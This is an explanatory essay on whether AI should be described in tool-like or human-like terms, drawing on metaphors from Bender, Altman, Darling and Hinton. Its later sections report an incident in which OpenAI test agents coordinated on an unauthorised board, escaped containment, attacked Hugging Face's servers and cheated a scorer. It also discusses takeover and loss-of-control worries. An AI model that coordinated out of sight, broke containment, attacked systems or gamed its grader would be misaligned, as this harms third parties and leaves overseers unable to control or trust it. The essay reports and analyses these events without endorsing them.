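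The last harm is dehumanisation, the idea that describing machines as people lowers our view of people. According to the National Education Policy Center, if we call it "writing" when a program recombines other people's text, and "counselling" when it produces sympathetic phrases, we may come to expect no more than that from human writers and counsellors. Bender (2024) argues that descriptions of AI dehumanise people in many ways. Bender (2026) gives the example of an argument that used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to compare people with language models. Bender objects that this likens Deafblind people, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human.

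A defender could answer that the comparison was about which senses a mind needs to form concepts, not about anyone's worth. But Bender's objection doesn't depend on the author's intentions, because a comparison can insult someone by accident. The objection is mainly moral, so it would stand even if anthropomorphic wording had no effect on trust.

### How common human-like wording is

Bender and Inie say that anthropomorphizing language "permeates" public discussion of AI. The journalist Zach Seward calls AI "the most anthropomorphized technology in history" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Four researchers, two of them at Iowa State University, tested part of this claim by searching more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "knows" and "learns", paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT" (SciTechDaily, *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?*, 2026).

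The researchers found few such pairings. The most common for AI was "needs", with 661 instances, and for ChatGPT it was "knows", with 32. "It's the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Jeanine Aune, one of the researchers, told News From The States. The team suggests that guidance from the Associated Press, which discourages reporters from attributing human emotions to AI, may have had an effect. Most of the 20 billion words in the collection are about other subjects, which makes the counts look smaller than they are, so it would be fairer to compare them with the number of sentences about AI.

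Many of the 661 instances weren't anthropomorphic either. The team compares "AI needs large amounts of data" to "the car needs gas". Other sentences, such as "AI needs to be trained", are about what people should do. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing AI as a person. The researchers conclude that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree.

Bender and Inie disagree with the Iowa State team about the verb "need". They list "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of wording that hides the people who build and use the systems. The sentence doesn't attribute a mind to AI, but it omits the company whose decision to expand a data centre increases its electricity use. The Iowa State team asks whether a sentence makes AI sound like a person, while Bender and Inie also ask whether it leaves people out.

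The result also depends on which words researchers count. Belošević, a researcher at Bielefeld University, analysed 41,358 German sentences containing the word "AI", taken from newspapers, technology blogs and other web texts from 2019 to 2024. She looked for biological metaphors and for words that present AI as doing, thinking or communicating. Words that present AI as doing something were the most common, and after the release of ChatGPT newspapers became the main source of human-like wording. But writers rarely used pronouns for AI.

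Both studies may well be right. Journalists seem to avoid writing that AI thinks or knows, but write more freely that it does things. The claim that human-like wording is everywhere is strongest if we count "helps" and "creates" as human-like, or if, like Bender and Inie, we count the name "artificial intelligence" itself, which appears in almost any article about AI.

### "A tool, not a creature"

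The companies that sell AI also call it a tool, often to reassure people. On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at a Senate subcommittee hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

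Talking about jobs, Altman said it was important to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, "as a tool, not a creature", and as a tool that people have a great deal of control over. The transcript was made in a hurry, but GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* quotes the same words.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". So he did not claim that a tool is harmless. Asked afterwards how soon AI might become self-aware, he told reporters that "creature" was "the wrong frame". According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, he also gave two examples of "scary AI": one that could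 design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems.

An audience could easily miss the second half of the message. Altman had already described AI as a tool at a dinner for members of Congress the night before the hearing, and Representative Ro Khanna told CNN (2023) that Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype".

Other people at the hearing drew different conclusions from similar comparisons. Christina Montgomery of IBM said AI is "just a tool" and asked Congress to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. Altman suggested licences and tests for the most capable models, which would regulate the technology. Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, and Blumenthal replied with a more frightening comparison to a tool, saying that some might call them a bomb in a china shop.

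Altman and the critics use "tool" to make different points. Altman emphasises that the user is in control, which reassures people but can also suggest that a user who comes to harm has misused the product. Bender and Inie emphasise that people built and sold the product and should answer for what it does. They warn that describing systems as human-like is "misleading at best, deadly at worst". They mostly fear that such wording makes people trust AI too much, while the journalism columnist Chad Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that it can exaggerate the perceived threats. Both could be true, since "a helpful tutor" and "a scheming agent" are both human-like.

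Altman's statements in 2026 are only partly consistent with his earlier position. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI* reports him saying that OpenAI wants to support people rather than replace them, which is close to that position. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* says he regrets making the technology seem "scary". But in a July interview he described the industry's next products as agents that keep working for long periods. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, gives AI employees and AI colleagues as examples. Bender and Inie would put both terms in their category of human roles.

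Sam Altman has become more worried about losing control of AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* covers a later interview in which he said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control over AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he opposes gradually handing control to AI systems and quotes him as saying "I don't want to be a Labrador," which compares humans, rather than AI, to an animal.

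Altman's Senate remark was only about GPT-4, which was far less capable than the systems of 2026. But he also told reporters to "keep talking about this as a tool". Comparing AI to a tool such as a chainsaw conveys the risk of losing control of it, but not the risk of gradually handing control to it.

### Three sentences rewritten

At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said of ChatGPT's mistakes that "it can be a convincing liar". Bender and Inie's method would change this to "ChatGPT can output false text that readers believe". The new version loses some force but very little information. It also removes the false suggestion that ChatGPT knew the truth and meant to deceive, since its mistakes required neither.

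Shortly after calling GPT-4 a tool, Altman told the senators that "GPT-4 will I think entirely automate away some jobs". But a tool doesn't do that unless someone uses it. "Employers will use GPT-4 to eliminate some jobs" is shorter and makes clear to workers who will make the decision. It doesn't explain why employers would be able to do this now when they couldn't before, so a writer would need to add a sentence about what GPT-4 is good for. The new wording is still a clear improvement, though a company probably wouldn't offer it unprompted.

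The last sentence, from Dnews, concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and says, in translation, that autonomous agents escaped from a controlled testing environment. A version that follows Bender and Inie might read: "OpenAI ran probabilistic, unverified software manipulators in a test environment that did not contain them." This rightly directs attention to OpenAI and its faulty barrier, whereas "escaped" suggests a prisoner who wanted to be free. But it leaves out the most alarming part of the story, that the software got out without a person directing each step. Adding that fact would lengthen a sentence that most readers would already stop reading because of terms like "manipulators".

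### Describing systems that work for hours

The main objection to functional wording, as that last rewriting illustrates, is that it becomes clumsy or uninformative when a system carries out a long task. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, most of which nobody specified. A writer can list every input and output accurately without telling the reader what the agent is likely to do next. The Christian Science Monitor's *How should we talk about artificial intelligence?* makes the general point that the public finds complicated computer processes easier to understand in terms of human thinking.

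Bender and Inie admit that their phrases can feel "a little clunky" and are longer than the usual ones, but say this isn't necessarily bad, because people should stop and think about what the technology does. That is reasonable advice for someone drafting a law or buying software for a hospital, but less useful to a journalist writing an eight-word headline.

A better reply is that functional wording can describe a pattern over time as well as a single output. In the invented case of the deleted files, the manager said the system heard the order and ignored it. Bender and Inie object to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore. They could instead write, "The company's software went on deleting files for eleven minutes after the operator told it to stop." That sentence is readable, names the company, and includes no guess about the cause. Similarly, someone who reads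 "after each refusal, the software sent a different request" would know to expect another attempt.

Some advocates of describing AI as a tool replace "goal" with "success condition". This works well for the racing boat, because the researchers had rewarded it for its score, and for Goedecke's chess program, whose success condition is winning. It works less well for a language model that does something its developers neither asked for nor expected. A writer who doesn't know the success condition can't report it, and may find "the system kept trying to get past the block" the most accurate short summary of a long record.

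Even "agent" has a technical meaning that doesn't mention a mind. Brookings explains that in early AI research an agent was a system that selects actions in an environment to do well on some measure of performance. A writer could give that definition once and then use the word alone, but readers may forget the definition and think of a human agent.

The dispute over length reflects a disagreement about evidence. McDermott held a researcher guilty of begging the question only "until proven innocent", so a program could in principle deserve the name UNDERSTAND. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They may be right that performance alone can't settle the question, but they don't explain what evidence could. People who already suspect that AI systems understand something will therefore think the new vocabulary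 also begs the question, by assuming that they don't.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to McDermott's position. It warns that human-like performance does not necessarily mean a human-like mind, but it considers agency, knowledge, understanding, reasoning, consciousness and moral competence separately, and recommends descriptions that fit each capacity. A reporter who followed this advice could write that an AI system planned a series of deletions, if tests and records supported that, without writing that it wanted the files gone.

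## The case for using several comparisons, each for a limited purpose

Some writers think that whether to compare AI to a tool or to a creature depends on what the listener needs to find out. In their view, neither comparison is the single correct one, just as a driver and a farmer want different maps of the same county.

Matthijs Maas defends this position in his 2023 review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI. He advises policymakers to consider which metaphor is useful for which purpose and to stop looking for the "correct" one.

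The invented case of the deleted files shows why this advice is appealing. A lawyer seeking compensation for the lost files can treat the system as a faulty product. An operator deciding whether to stay at the desk after typing the stop instruction does better to compare the system to a badly trained dog, which may not obey. Both people can be right even if they disagree about what the system is.

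### Five questions about AI

The review sorts its 55 comparisons into five groups, according to the question that each one answers.

| Question | Example | What the example draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | An alien | Incomprehensibility and deception |
| How does it work? | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias, and the lack of true understanding |
| How do people relate to it? | An animal | Partial autonomy, liability, protection from abuse |
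| What do people use it for? | A forklift for the intellect | Help with existing jobs, and unfair advantages |
| What are its side effects? | A pollutant | Energy use, or damage to online information |

"Alien" describes what AI is, while "tool" describes how people relate to it, so the two words don't strictly contradict each other. An alien that someone put to work would also be a tool. Some of the disagreement between the two camps may therefore come from people answering different questions. But it is not all a misunderstanding, because Jack Clark and Sam Altman also gave different impressions of how much control people have over AI.

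The count of 55 is generous, since it includes phrases such as "generator of legal uncertainty" that are descriptions rather than comparisons. The review includes them because even a dry definition can direct attention. It cites research which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Defining AI by human-like performance may lead policymakers to think more about future threats.

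### How a comparison selects a rule

According to the review, comparisons affect a technology at every stage, from early investment to court cases. Some scholars argue that after General Motors cancelled its EV1, engineers stayed committed to electric cars partly because people had started calling them "computers on wheels." Comparisons also influence which academics study a technology, which of its problems reach politicians, which remedies they consider, and how judges apply existing laws.

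Much of the evidence for the earlier stages is historical, and it is rarely possible to separate the effect of a phrase from other causes in such evidence. According to an argument mentioned in the review, vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots". Another possible reason for the difference is that governments wanted autonomous weapons more than blinding lasers.

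The evidence from courts is better because judges, especially in common law countries, openly reason by analogy. For example, a chatbot might falsely accuse a real person. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, the company that runs it may have some of this protection, but if it is more like an author, the company may be liable for everything the chatbot writes, which would make many chatbots much less profitable.

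For this question, an author seems a better comparison than a search engine. A search engine leads the reader to an accusation somebody else wrote, whereas the chatbot's accusation may not exist anywhere else. That doesn't make the chatbot an author for other purposes, such as deciding who owns the copyright in a poem.

Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. If they treat the system as a weapon, they ask whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and who ordered its use. A combatant has its own duties and can be tried for breaking them, but trying a drone would be difficult. If the system is like a child soldier, the wrong occurs earlier, when someone decides to send it into battle at all.

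Sometimes all the available comparisons are poor. In debates over whether developers should publish AI models that criminals could misuse, one side compares AI research to open science, where researchers share their findings. The other compares it to computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders because they can repair it. The review warns that both comparisons may mislead. For example, if a new model makes it easier to deceive people, defenders can't fix the problem with a software update.

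The review goes too far, though, when it claims that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable. It also warns that comparisons may attribute characteristics to a technology that it doesn't have, and a comparison that does this is wrong. For example, the claim that image generators are collage tools depends on whether they store copies of pictures. An engineer can check that, and the answer is the same whatever purpose the comparison serves.

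### Oxen

In *The New Breed* (2022), Kate Darling, a human-robot interaction researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes animals as a model for thinking about robots. She objects to the usual comparison with humans because it confuses people about what machines can do, exaggerates the fear of losing jobs and raises strange questions about responsibility. Her main objection is that people who think of robots as artificial humans assume that robots will replace humans, and overlook the choices that companies and governments still have.

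Animals have supplemented human abilities instead. Oxen pulled ploughs, pigeons carried messages and dolphins learned to find underwater mines. Like robots, animals sense their surroundings, learn, and make their own decisions, and Darling calls them "autonomous, sometimes unpredictable agents". People have therefore had thousands of years to work out who should pay when such an agent does damage.

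The law on oxen in the Book of Exodus is a good example, because it makes an owner's liability depend on what he knew about the animal. If an ox with no history of goring kills someone, the ox is killed but the owner goes free. If people had warned the owner about the ox and he failed to keep it in, he may be put to death too.

A similar rule for AI would make a company's liability depend on what it knew about its system. AI companies publish reports on the misbehaviour they find in tests, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. But a company that ran no tests could claim ignorance, so lawmakers would also have to make testing compulsory.

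In a review, Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023) list some of the measures Darling draws from this history, including licences for owners or operators, disclosure of risks, and mandatory training. Nearly all the duties fall on the people who make or own the machine.

Darling says plainly that robots are not animals. Animals can feel, while a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does. She can train a dog to fetch a ball but not to vacuum the floor, and yet the dog copes better with surprises than any machine. (She was writing in 2021, and AI systems have since become much better at handling the unexpected.)

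Darling's proposal also fits some machines better than others. Times Higher Education's review of *The New Breed* describes the book as largely about physical robots, although Corbyn reports in *AI ethicist Kate Darling* that Darling recommends the comparison for AI as well. An ox has one owner, who can usually see where it is. A chatbot may involve one company that trained the model, another that built a product with it, and a customer who typed the request. If we follow the comparison and hold the owner responsible, we still have to decide which of them is the owner.

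### Tiger cubs

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares AI to an animal for a different reason. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* quotes him as saying in April 2025 that we are like somebody with a "really cute tiger cub", and that we should worry unless we can be very sure it won't want to kill us when it grows up. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that in the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess".

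The comparison with a cub works very well for one purpose, which is to explain why a weak AI system's good behaviour may be little evidence of how a stronger one will behave. A cub that has never hurt anyone gives its owner no evidence about the adult, because it is still too small to do much harm.

But the comparison also assumes what Hinton needs to show. People know from experience with adult tigers that cubs grow up to be dangerous, but nobody has encountered the AI systems that worry Hinton most, and people disagree about whether those systems will be dangerous. Hinton did offer the cub as a way to understand the problem "emotionally", and it serves that purpose.

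Hinton later chose another comparison. Fortune (2025) reported his suggestion that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it surpassed them. Humans keep the animal in the first comparison and are the babies in the second. The two are compatible because they serve different purposes. The cub comparison explains why Hinton is worried, and the mother comparison describes what a solution might look like, though not how to build it.

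Darling and Hinton both start from the fact that animals don't always do what people want. Darling uses it to calm what she calls moral panic, because she is thinking of species that people domesticated long ago and the rules that grew up around them. Hinton, who is thinking of a wild animal and how fast it grows, uses the same fact to cause concern.

The word "animal" can also lead to a third judgment. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it suggests a being that may deserve empathy or protection from abuse. Even a comparison with a tiger can be an argument for kindness, since tigers are endangered. Grommé and colleagues report that some people in Japan mourn their robotic dogs. Darling thinks a debate about robots' inherent rights is the "wrong conversation", but expects empathy to influence the law anyway.

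Saying "AI is like an animal" therefore conveys very little until the speaker names the animal and the feature being compared. Domestication also took a very long time, and oxen changed little from one year to the next, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Darling's comparison is more useful for deciding who should pay for damage by a familiar system, and Hinton's for deciding how much to trust the next one.

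### The android fallacy

The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart are more worried about comparisons with people. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they warn lawmakers against the "android fallacy", the mistake of treating robots as a kind of person. They argue that robots, even very sophisticated ones, are tools, and that people will more easily forget this as robots need less supervision. On this view, a hospital robot with a friendly face should fall under the same rules as a faceless one that does the same work.

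Lawmakers have come close to this mistake. InsideHook reports that in 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested a legal status for robots that would make the robots, rather than their creators, liable for harm. It never became law. Darling compares such ideas to the trials that Europeans held for animals in the 15th century, in which the animals sometimes had attorneys. People gave up these trials because an animal cannot bear human responsibility, and Darling thinks that a robot can't either.

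Giving a machine legal status doesn't have to involve anthropomorphism. Companies are legal persons, and nobody concludes that they have feelings. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a legislator could grant AI a similar status for purely practical reasons. The better objection is that a machine has no money to pay its victims unless the law makes someone provide it.

Richards and Smart compare robots to tools and Darling compares them to animals, but they largely agree about liability, because people are responsible under both comparisons. They differ mainly in what counts as carelessness. A toolmaker is careless if they fail to prevent a defect, but an animal's keeper can be careless even when there is no defect, by failing to expect that the animal might misbehave.

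### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit, tests ways of talking about social issues on members of the public. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) describes the institute's research with 8,255 people in the United States. Most of the research concerned one limited purpose, explaining that AI can reproduce society's biases.

In 50 interviews in December 2022, researchers compared AI to an amplifier, a telescope, steroids, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. Survey experiments with 7,867 adults tested texts in which AI echoes or amplifies society's biases, mines data, or tapes shreds of data back together. None of the comparisons involved an animal or other creature, so we can't conclude from this research whether AI sounds more dangerous when compared to a tool or to a creature.

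The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a short text or to a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated a series of statements. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was only 1.75% higher among people who read the "echo" text alone than in the control group, and 6.5% higher among those who read a version adding that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. The "amplify" text lowered the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%. It also raised agreement that biased AI causes harm, by 3.6%, but FrameWorks considers that result marginal.

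These effects are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them. The texts also stated directly that AI can be biased and can cause "real harm", and the control group read no such statements. Some participants may have been agreeing with what they had read half a minute before. To test the effect of the word "echo", the researchers would have needed a second text with the same facts and no metaphor.

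No survey question measured perceived danger in general. The surveys covered beliefs about bias, support for regulation, and confidence that governments, companies or society could reduce bias. They also covered misconceptions, such as the belief that AI feels emotions, and how much people cared about the issue. The closest questions were whether biased AI harms ethnic minorities and whether the government should urgently reduce potential harms from AI, but someone could answer yes to both and still consider AI less dangerous than a car.

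The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to use "echo" to explain where an AI system's bias comes from and "amplify" to explain how it spreads. It also advises them to make clear that AI echoes society's biases rather than those of individual programmers, and to give real examples, such as police software that relies on past arrests. The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are.

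That last addition did seem to reduce fear, but the evidence comes only from interviews and focus groups. FrameWorks reports that some participants who had said AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks regards this as progress because it moves the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns".

People who stop believing that AI has feelings make a new mistake if they therefore stop worrying about losing control of it. Software can get out of control without being conscious, just as a forest fire can. Clark made a similar point about his creature essay when he denied that his argument depended on sentience. FrameWorks acknowledges a different drawback of telling people that AI lacks human awareness: they may conclude that it is objective and free of error.

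The research was also done before AI agents were in wide use. FrameWorks dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, although it also says that testing of the messages ran from December 2022 to August 2024. "Echo" is still a good word for a system that repeats the prejudices in its data, but it doesn't suit an agent that works through a long task by itself, because an echo never does anything new.

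### Choosing whichever comparison suits

A speaker with 55 comparisons to choose from can probably find one for any conclusion. In *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust accuse Altman of choosing comparisons this way. At a summit in February 2026, he answered complaints about the energy needed to train AI by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Yet he had earlier told people to think of AI systems as tools and not as creatures, a comparison that Pease and colleagues say he used to counter regulation.

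The motive they give for the second comparison is doubtful, at least for the 2023 Senate hearing, where Altman called GPT-4 a tool and also proposed licences for powerful models. Using two comparisons for two questions is also not a fault in itself. But the human comparison doesn't answer the question about energy. People worry because new data centres add to the demand for electricity, on top of the energy already used to raise children.

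Insisting on a single comparison wouldn't prevent this kind of abuse, since a speaker could pick the most convenient one at the start and keep using it. But it would let listeners hold the speaker to the comparison's awkward implications, which someone with many comparisons can escape by switching to another.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests questions that make this harder, including which features of AI a comparison draws attention to, which it hides, what other comparisons the speaker could have used, and what rules would follow from each. A speaker with something to sell has little reason to ask these questions, so journalists and other listeners need to.

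The journalist Derek Thompson did this in an interview with Clark in March 2026. *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026) includes his point that Anthropic has repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that letting Nvidia export advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". American law doesn't allow private companies to build nuclear weapons, so Thompson asked why it should allow them to build AI for profit.

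Clark replied that AI is "fundamentally like everything". He compared it to a single factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons, and said society has to decide how to govern the factory and what to do with each of its products. Thompson pressed him on why the nuclear comparison seemed to apply almost everywhere except to private ownership. Clark said that Anthropic had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a government agency, to test its models on nuclear technology. He said companies should identify dangerous abilities and work with the government to keep them out of their products.

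The factory comparison helps explain why a spreadsheet assistant and a system that could help design a weapon need different rules, even if both rely on the same model. It also lets Clark apply the nuclear comparison only to the dangerous products. But Thompson had asked who should own the factory, and Clark mostly addressed which products should be allowed to leave it. Few governments would leave a factory in private hands if one of its production lines made nuclear weapons, even if the other lines made scooters.

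## The dispute over how to describe the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of its AI agents, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, reported these figures in an investigation published on August 26.

People began to argue about the wording well before that report. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (July 23, 2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam. He objected to describing the AI as acting on its own, because people had decided to switch off some of its safeguards. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the AI had, as far as anyone could tell, done the hack "all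 by itself". He compared it to a student who leaves the exam room to steal the answer key from the teacher's house.

Others argued over the word "rogue". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says the word let the companies blame the model and not their own experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* took the opposite view, that people who called it anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue were missing the point. ("Misaligned" means that a system pursues something its developers did not intend.)

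### Patel's three civilizations

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations" on August 29. He had spent three days reading the METR and Redwood report and another by OpenAI, and wanted to retell them in plain English. He divides events at OpenAI from May to July into three "civilizations" of agents, the second of which attacked Hugging Face. He casts the agent that started the agents' message board as Philip of Macedon and the one that took over as coordinator as Alexander the Great. He writes that agents are "giddy with excitement" when they find the board and die when their runs end, and he calls those that risk failing the test to help the others "brave comrades".

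Outside its passages on the Macedonians, the essay also gives an ordinary explanation that includes much of what critics accused Patel of hiding. He writes that OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI then gave many of the agents tasks that really were impossible, about 30% to 40% of them by the test designers' estimate. He calls the company's training "sloppy" and its grading program "lazy".

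### What the critics objected to

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the essay "dangerously misleading". In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, he compares agents following their code to water finding its way down a slope. According to Gizmodo, he also warns that people who attribute human qualities to software without feelings may decide that it is conscious and deserves legal rights.

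Seth's objection applies much more to some of Patel's words than to others. "Giddy" and "delighted" attribute experience to the agents, which nobody has shown they have, while "coordinated" attributes only agency. People feel protective towards things that seem able to suffer, so the words about feelings are the most likely to encourage claims to rights. The comparison with water is less helpful, because some of the agents did something like accepting a worse result for themselves to help another agent, which water never does.

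The economist Christian Catalini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained instead that anthropomorphism hides the role of training and incentives. He denied that the agents wanted to escape or sacrifice themselves, and said they were solving the kind of problem their developers had repeatedly trained them to score well on. He also blamed the race between AI companies, in which a company's strongest incentive is to avoid anything that delays a better model, including security.

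This is a little unfair to Patel, who does describe the training, though he says less about the race. Catalini's explanation also allows that the agents had goals. If parents pay a child for good marks, the payments explain why the child wants good marks, but the child still wants them.

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, told everyone to read the essay and praised its timeline. But he objected that the agents were not civilizations and had no more desires than a CPU thread, a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out. He is right about the word "civilization", since the second so-called civilization lasted less than a week. But his argument about desires would also rule out desires in people, because a single brain cell has none either, and whether a system has goals depends on how the whole system behaves.

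On August 28, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked AI safety researchers to remain scientific and to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had described the agents' behaviour as altruistic and self-sacrificing. Her post appeared the day before Patel's essay, though she is often grouped with his critics.

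"Suicide" is certainly a bad word for the end of a computer process. But Yudkowsky was alarmed that some agents accepted a worse chance of passing so that others could learn something, and "shutdown" would leave that out. The writer Venkatesh Rao calls these episodes "self-risking" experiments, a term that includes this fact without suggesting love or despair.

Several critics were mainly concerned with responsibility. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of intent benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models look powerful. Breunig, in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that news articles emphasize what the models did over the role of the people who trained and tested them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language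 of AI*, says that words like "rogue" and "conspiring" make it easy to forget OpenAI's own failures. OpenAI's report describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Goedecke replies that using human-like language doesn't excuse anyone. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, he writes, people would blame OpenAI without first having to prove that interns are machines. He is right as a matter of logic, but Khlaaf and Olson are worried about where readers direct their attention. That is an empirical question, which experiments on blame can settle.

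Later information has also weakened some of the claims about responsibility. Cools said in July that the AI had followed specific instructions, but according to Patel, the agents were told to use only the weakness they had been given and warned that they would otherwise fail. Cools's point about the safeguards still holds, because people did choose to reduce them.

### Whether anyone can avoid human terms

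Patel answered his critics in an addendum, writing that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and collaboration when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research but did not take part in the investigation, was more cautious. He told Axios that the agents aren't human, but that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without anthropomorphizing language.

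Mallen's version is easier to defend. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, asks for the dry style of a crash report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says only that models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". But even that wording isn't purely mechanical, since resorting to a strategy implies trying to achieve something. Patel seems right that a useful account needs words for goals, but he gives no comparable reason for keeping words for feelings, and "giddy" could be cut without losing information.

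He also concedes that his warning doesn't depend on his vocabulary. He thinks the important question is whether smarter models could manipulate the training of their successors, and that anyone who believes this is possible should be very worried, whatever they call the models. Jack Clark said much the same about sentience after his creature speech. The word "civilization" therefore mainly makes the story more vivid.

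Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the METR and Redwood report, explained in an interview with Patel why the agents seem human in some ways. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, which gives it concepts such as sacrifice. They then reward it for completing difficult tasks, which produces software that pursues goals creatively. She finds it "silly" not to talk about the agents' motives and goals, but says their drives are alien in many ways.

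### Who took which side

In Nosian Magazine on September 3, Hurley reported finding no consistent pattern in who objected. The commentator Jon Stokes had suggested that company culture explained the split, with Google's employees treating AI as a fairly normal technology and Anthropic's treating it as human-like. But Google DeepMind employs both Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, who warned against too little anthropomorphism. At OpenAI, Sam Altman still calls the technology a tool, while the researcher known as Roon prefers to describe it in human terms.

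Hurley counts Anthropic as a partial exception because its researchers seem to agree with one another. One of them, Andy Hall, described a "hive mind" whose agents threw their digital bodies against electric wires. Hurley's account relies on a few posts on X, which are good evidence that colleagues disagree but don't reliably show what most people at any company think.

After her article, Robert Wright, who writes about science and religion, defended comparing AI to humans in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*. He argues that AI systems perform the core functions of a human mind, even though their builders do not understand how that mind works.

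### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to talk about a machine's goals without first settling what it feels. An observer works out what the system would believe, given the information it has, and what it would want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett contrasted this with predicting behaviour from physics, or from knowledge of what something is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its parts.

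The stance is justified only if it improves predictions. It does so for Goedecke's chess program, since a player who assumes that the program wants to win can often guess its next move. Saying that a parked car wants to stay where it is adds nothing to saying that it is parked. By this standard, "the agents wanted to pass the test" is acceptable if it helps someone anticipate what the agents did next. "The agents were delighted" needs a separate defence, which would have to show that assuming delight changes the prediction.

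The stance also doesn't require the wants to be human. We can predict a chess program well by assuming it cares only about winning, which is true of very few people.

### One episode in three vocabularies

The apparent self-sacrifice by some agents caused the most argument. Many agents had found the right answers by cheating. They had wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer and fail those that had cheated. Some therefore let themselves be scored early, expecting that they might fail, so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked.

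| Vocabulary | What happened | What to expect next | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others pass | Agents will volunteer when the others gain a lot, and refuse when they gain little | Monitor agents' plans and messages, and change the goals they learn |
| Mechanical | Training had rewarded persistence and teamwork, and copies of one model reacted alike | The same behaviour, wherever agents that can reach each other meet impossible tasks | Remove impossible tasks and change what training rewards |
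| Organisational | OpenAI set faulty tasks, reduced safeguards and missed warnings | Similar incidents at any company that tests capable models under the same pressure | Better isolation and monitoring, with outside checks |

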